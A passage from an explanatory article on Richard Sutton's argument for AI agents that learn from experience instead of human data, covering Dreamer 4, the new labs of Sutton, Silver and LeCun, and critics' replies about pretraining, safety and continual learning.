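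In September 2025, Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, also at DeepMind, introduced Dreamer 4, an agent trained inside a learned model of the game Minecraft. The model learned to predict video of the game from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The agent's policy first imitated the players and then improved by RL inside the model's predictions, without playing the real game. When tested in the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Obtaining a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

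Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can practise inside a learned world model when real trials are expensive, but it learned from human recordings. Its predecessor, DreamerV3, had found diamonds without such recordings, but it had easier controls, with single commands for crafting, and received a reward for each of 12 milestones. Sutton also wants a different kind of model. At his July talk, he criticised world models that simulate low-level physics and said a model should predict things such as whether taking a certain job would make someone happy.

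### Three companies

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that would learn and plan on 20 watts, without storing or replaying data. One Nvidia H100 processor, by comparison, uses up to 700 watts. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) described the company as in its earliest stages. Oak Lab announced in November that Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners had invested an undisclosed amount (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital, and Amplify*).

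Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to pursue RL that doesn't imitate human data. It has no product and probably won't have one for some time, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Silver's strongest evidence is still his work at DeepMind on programs such as AlphaZero.

Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which also raised over $1 billion with no plans for revenue, is developing the kind of world model he proposed in 2022. The best demonstration so far, V-JEPA 2, comes from his former employer, Meta. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm that used the model to plan could pick up and move objects it hadn't seen before. LeCun agrees with Sutton that text isn't enough, but he would have an agent learn from a lot of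 video before it acts.

### What critics answer

When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton in September 2025, he pointed out that people learn a great deal from one another. His example was hunting seals in the Arctic, which requires a long series of techniques that no one could work out alone. Sutton replied that imitation is a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. He may be right about how animals learn to move but wrong about what makes human intelligence unusual. An agent that learned only from its own trials would have to rediscover what many generations of people found out. It could learn from people it met, as children do, but then it would be using human knowledge too.

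Pretraining supplies much of that knowledge efficiently. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, IBM researcher Matt Riemer said that RL had lacked enough understanding of the world to explore sensibly, and that language models are starting to provide it. In the same article, Andrew Barto, who worked with Sutton on the pole-balancing program of 1983, pointed out that physical experience is much slower than simulation and that a robot's errors can damage it. Sutton's non-profit institute, Openmind, is trying to reduce the risk of damage with a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where robots will be sturdy enough for months of trial and error.

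Human data may also make an agent safer. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that language models pick up roughly normal human values from text, which developers can then adjust. An agent trained only on reward doesn't start with those values. At Tsinghua, Sutton advised researchers not to let commercial uses, optimality or even safety distract them from understanding intelligence.

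Pretrained models have so far handled a wider range of tasks than agents that learn from experience alone. Streaming agents, DiscoRL and DreamerV3 learned games and simulated control tasks, while pretrained models write software, prove theorems and play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These results don't settle which method learns better, because developers have spent far more on pretrained models and none of these experiments compared the two kinds of agent on the same tasks with the same computing power.

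Language models might also acquire the ability to learn continually, which Sutton says they lack. In 2025 Patel called this lack a "huge huge problem", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might be easier to solve than it seemed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that models can already learn a short game by playing it, but not that they can keep improving over longer periods.
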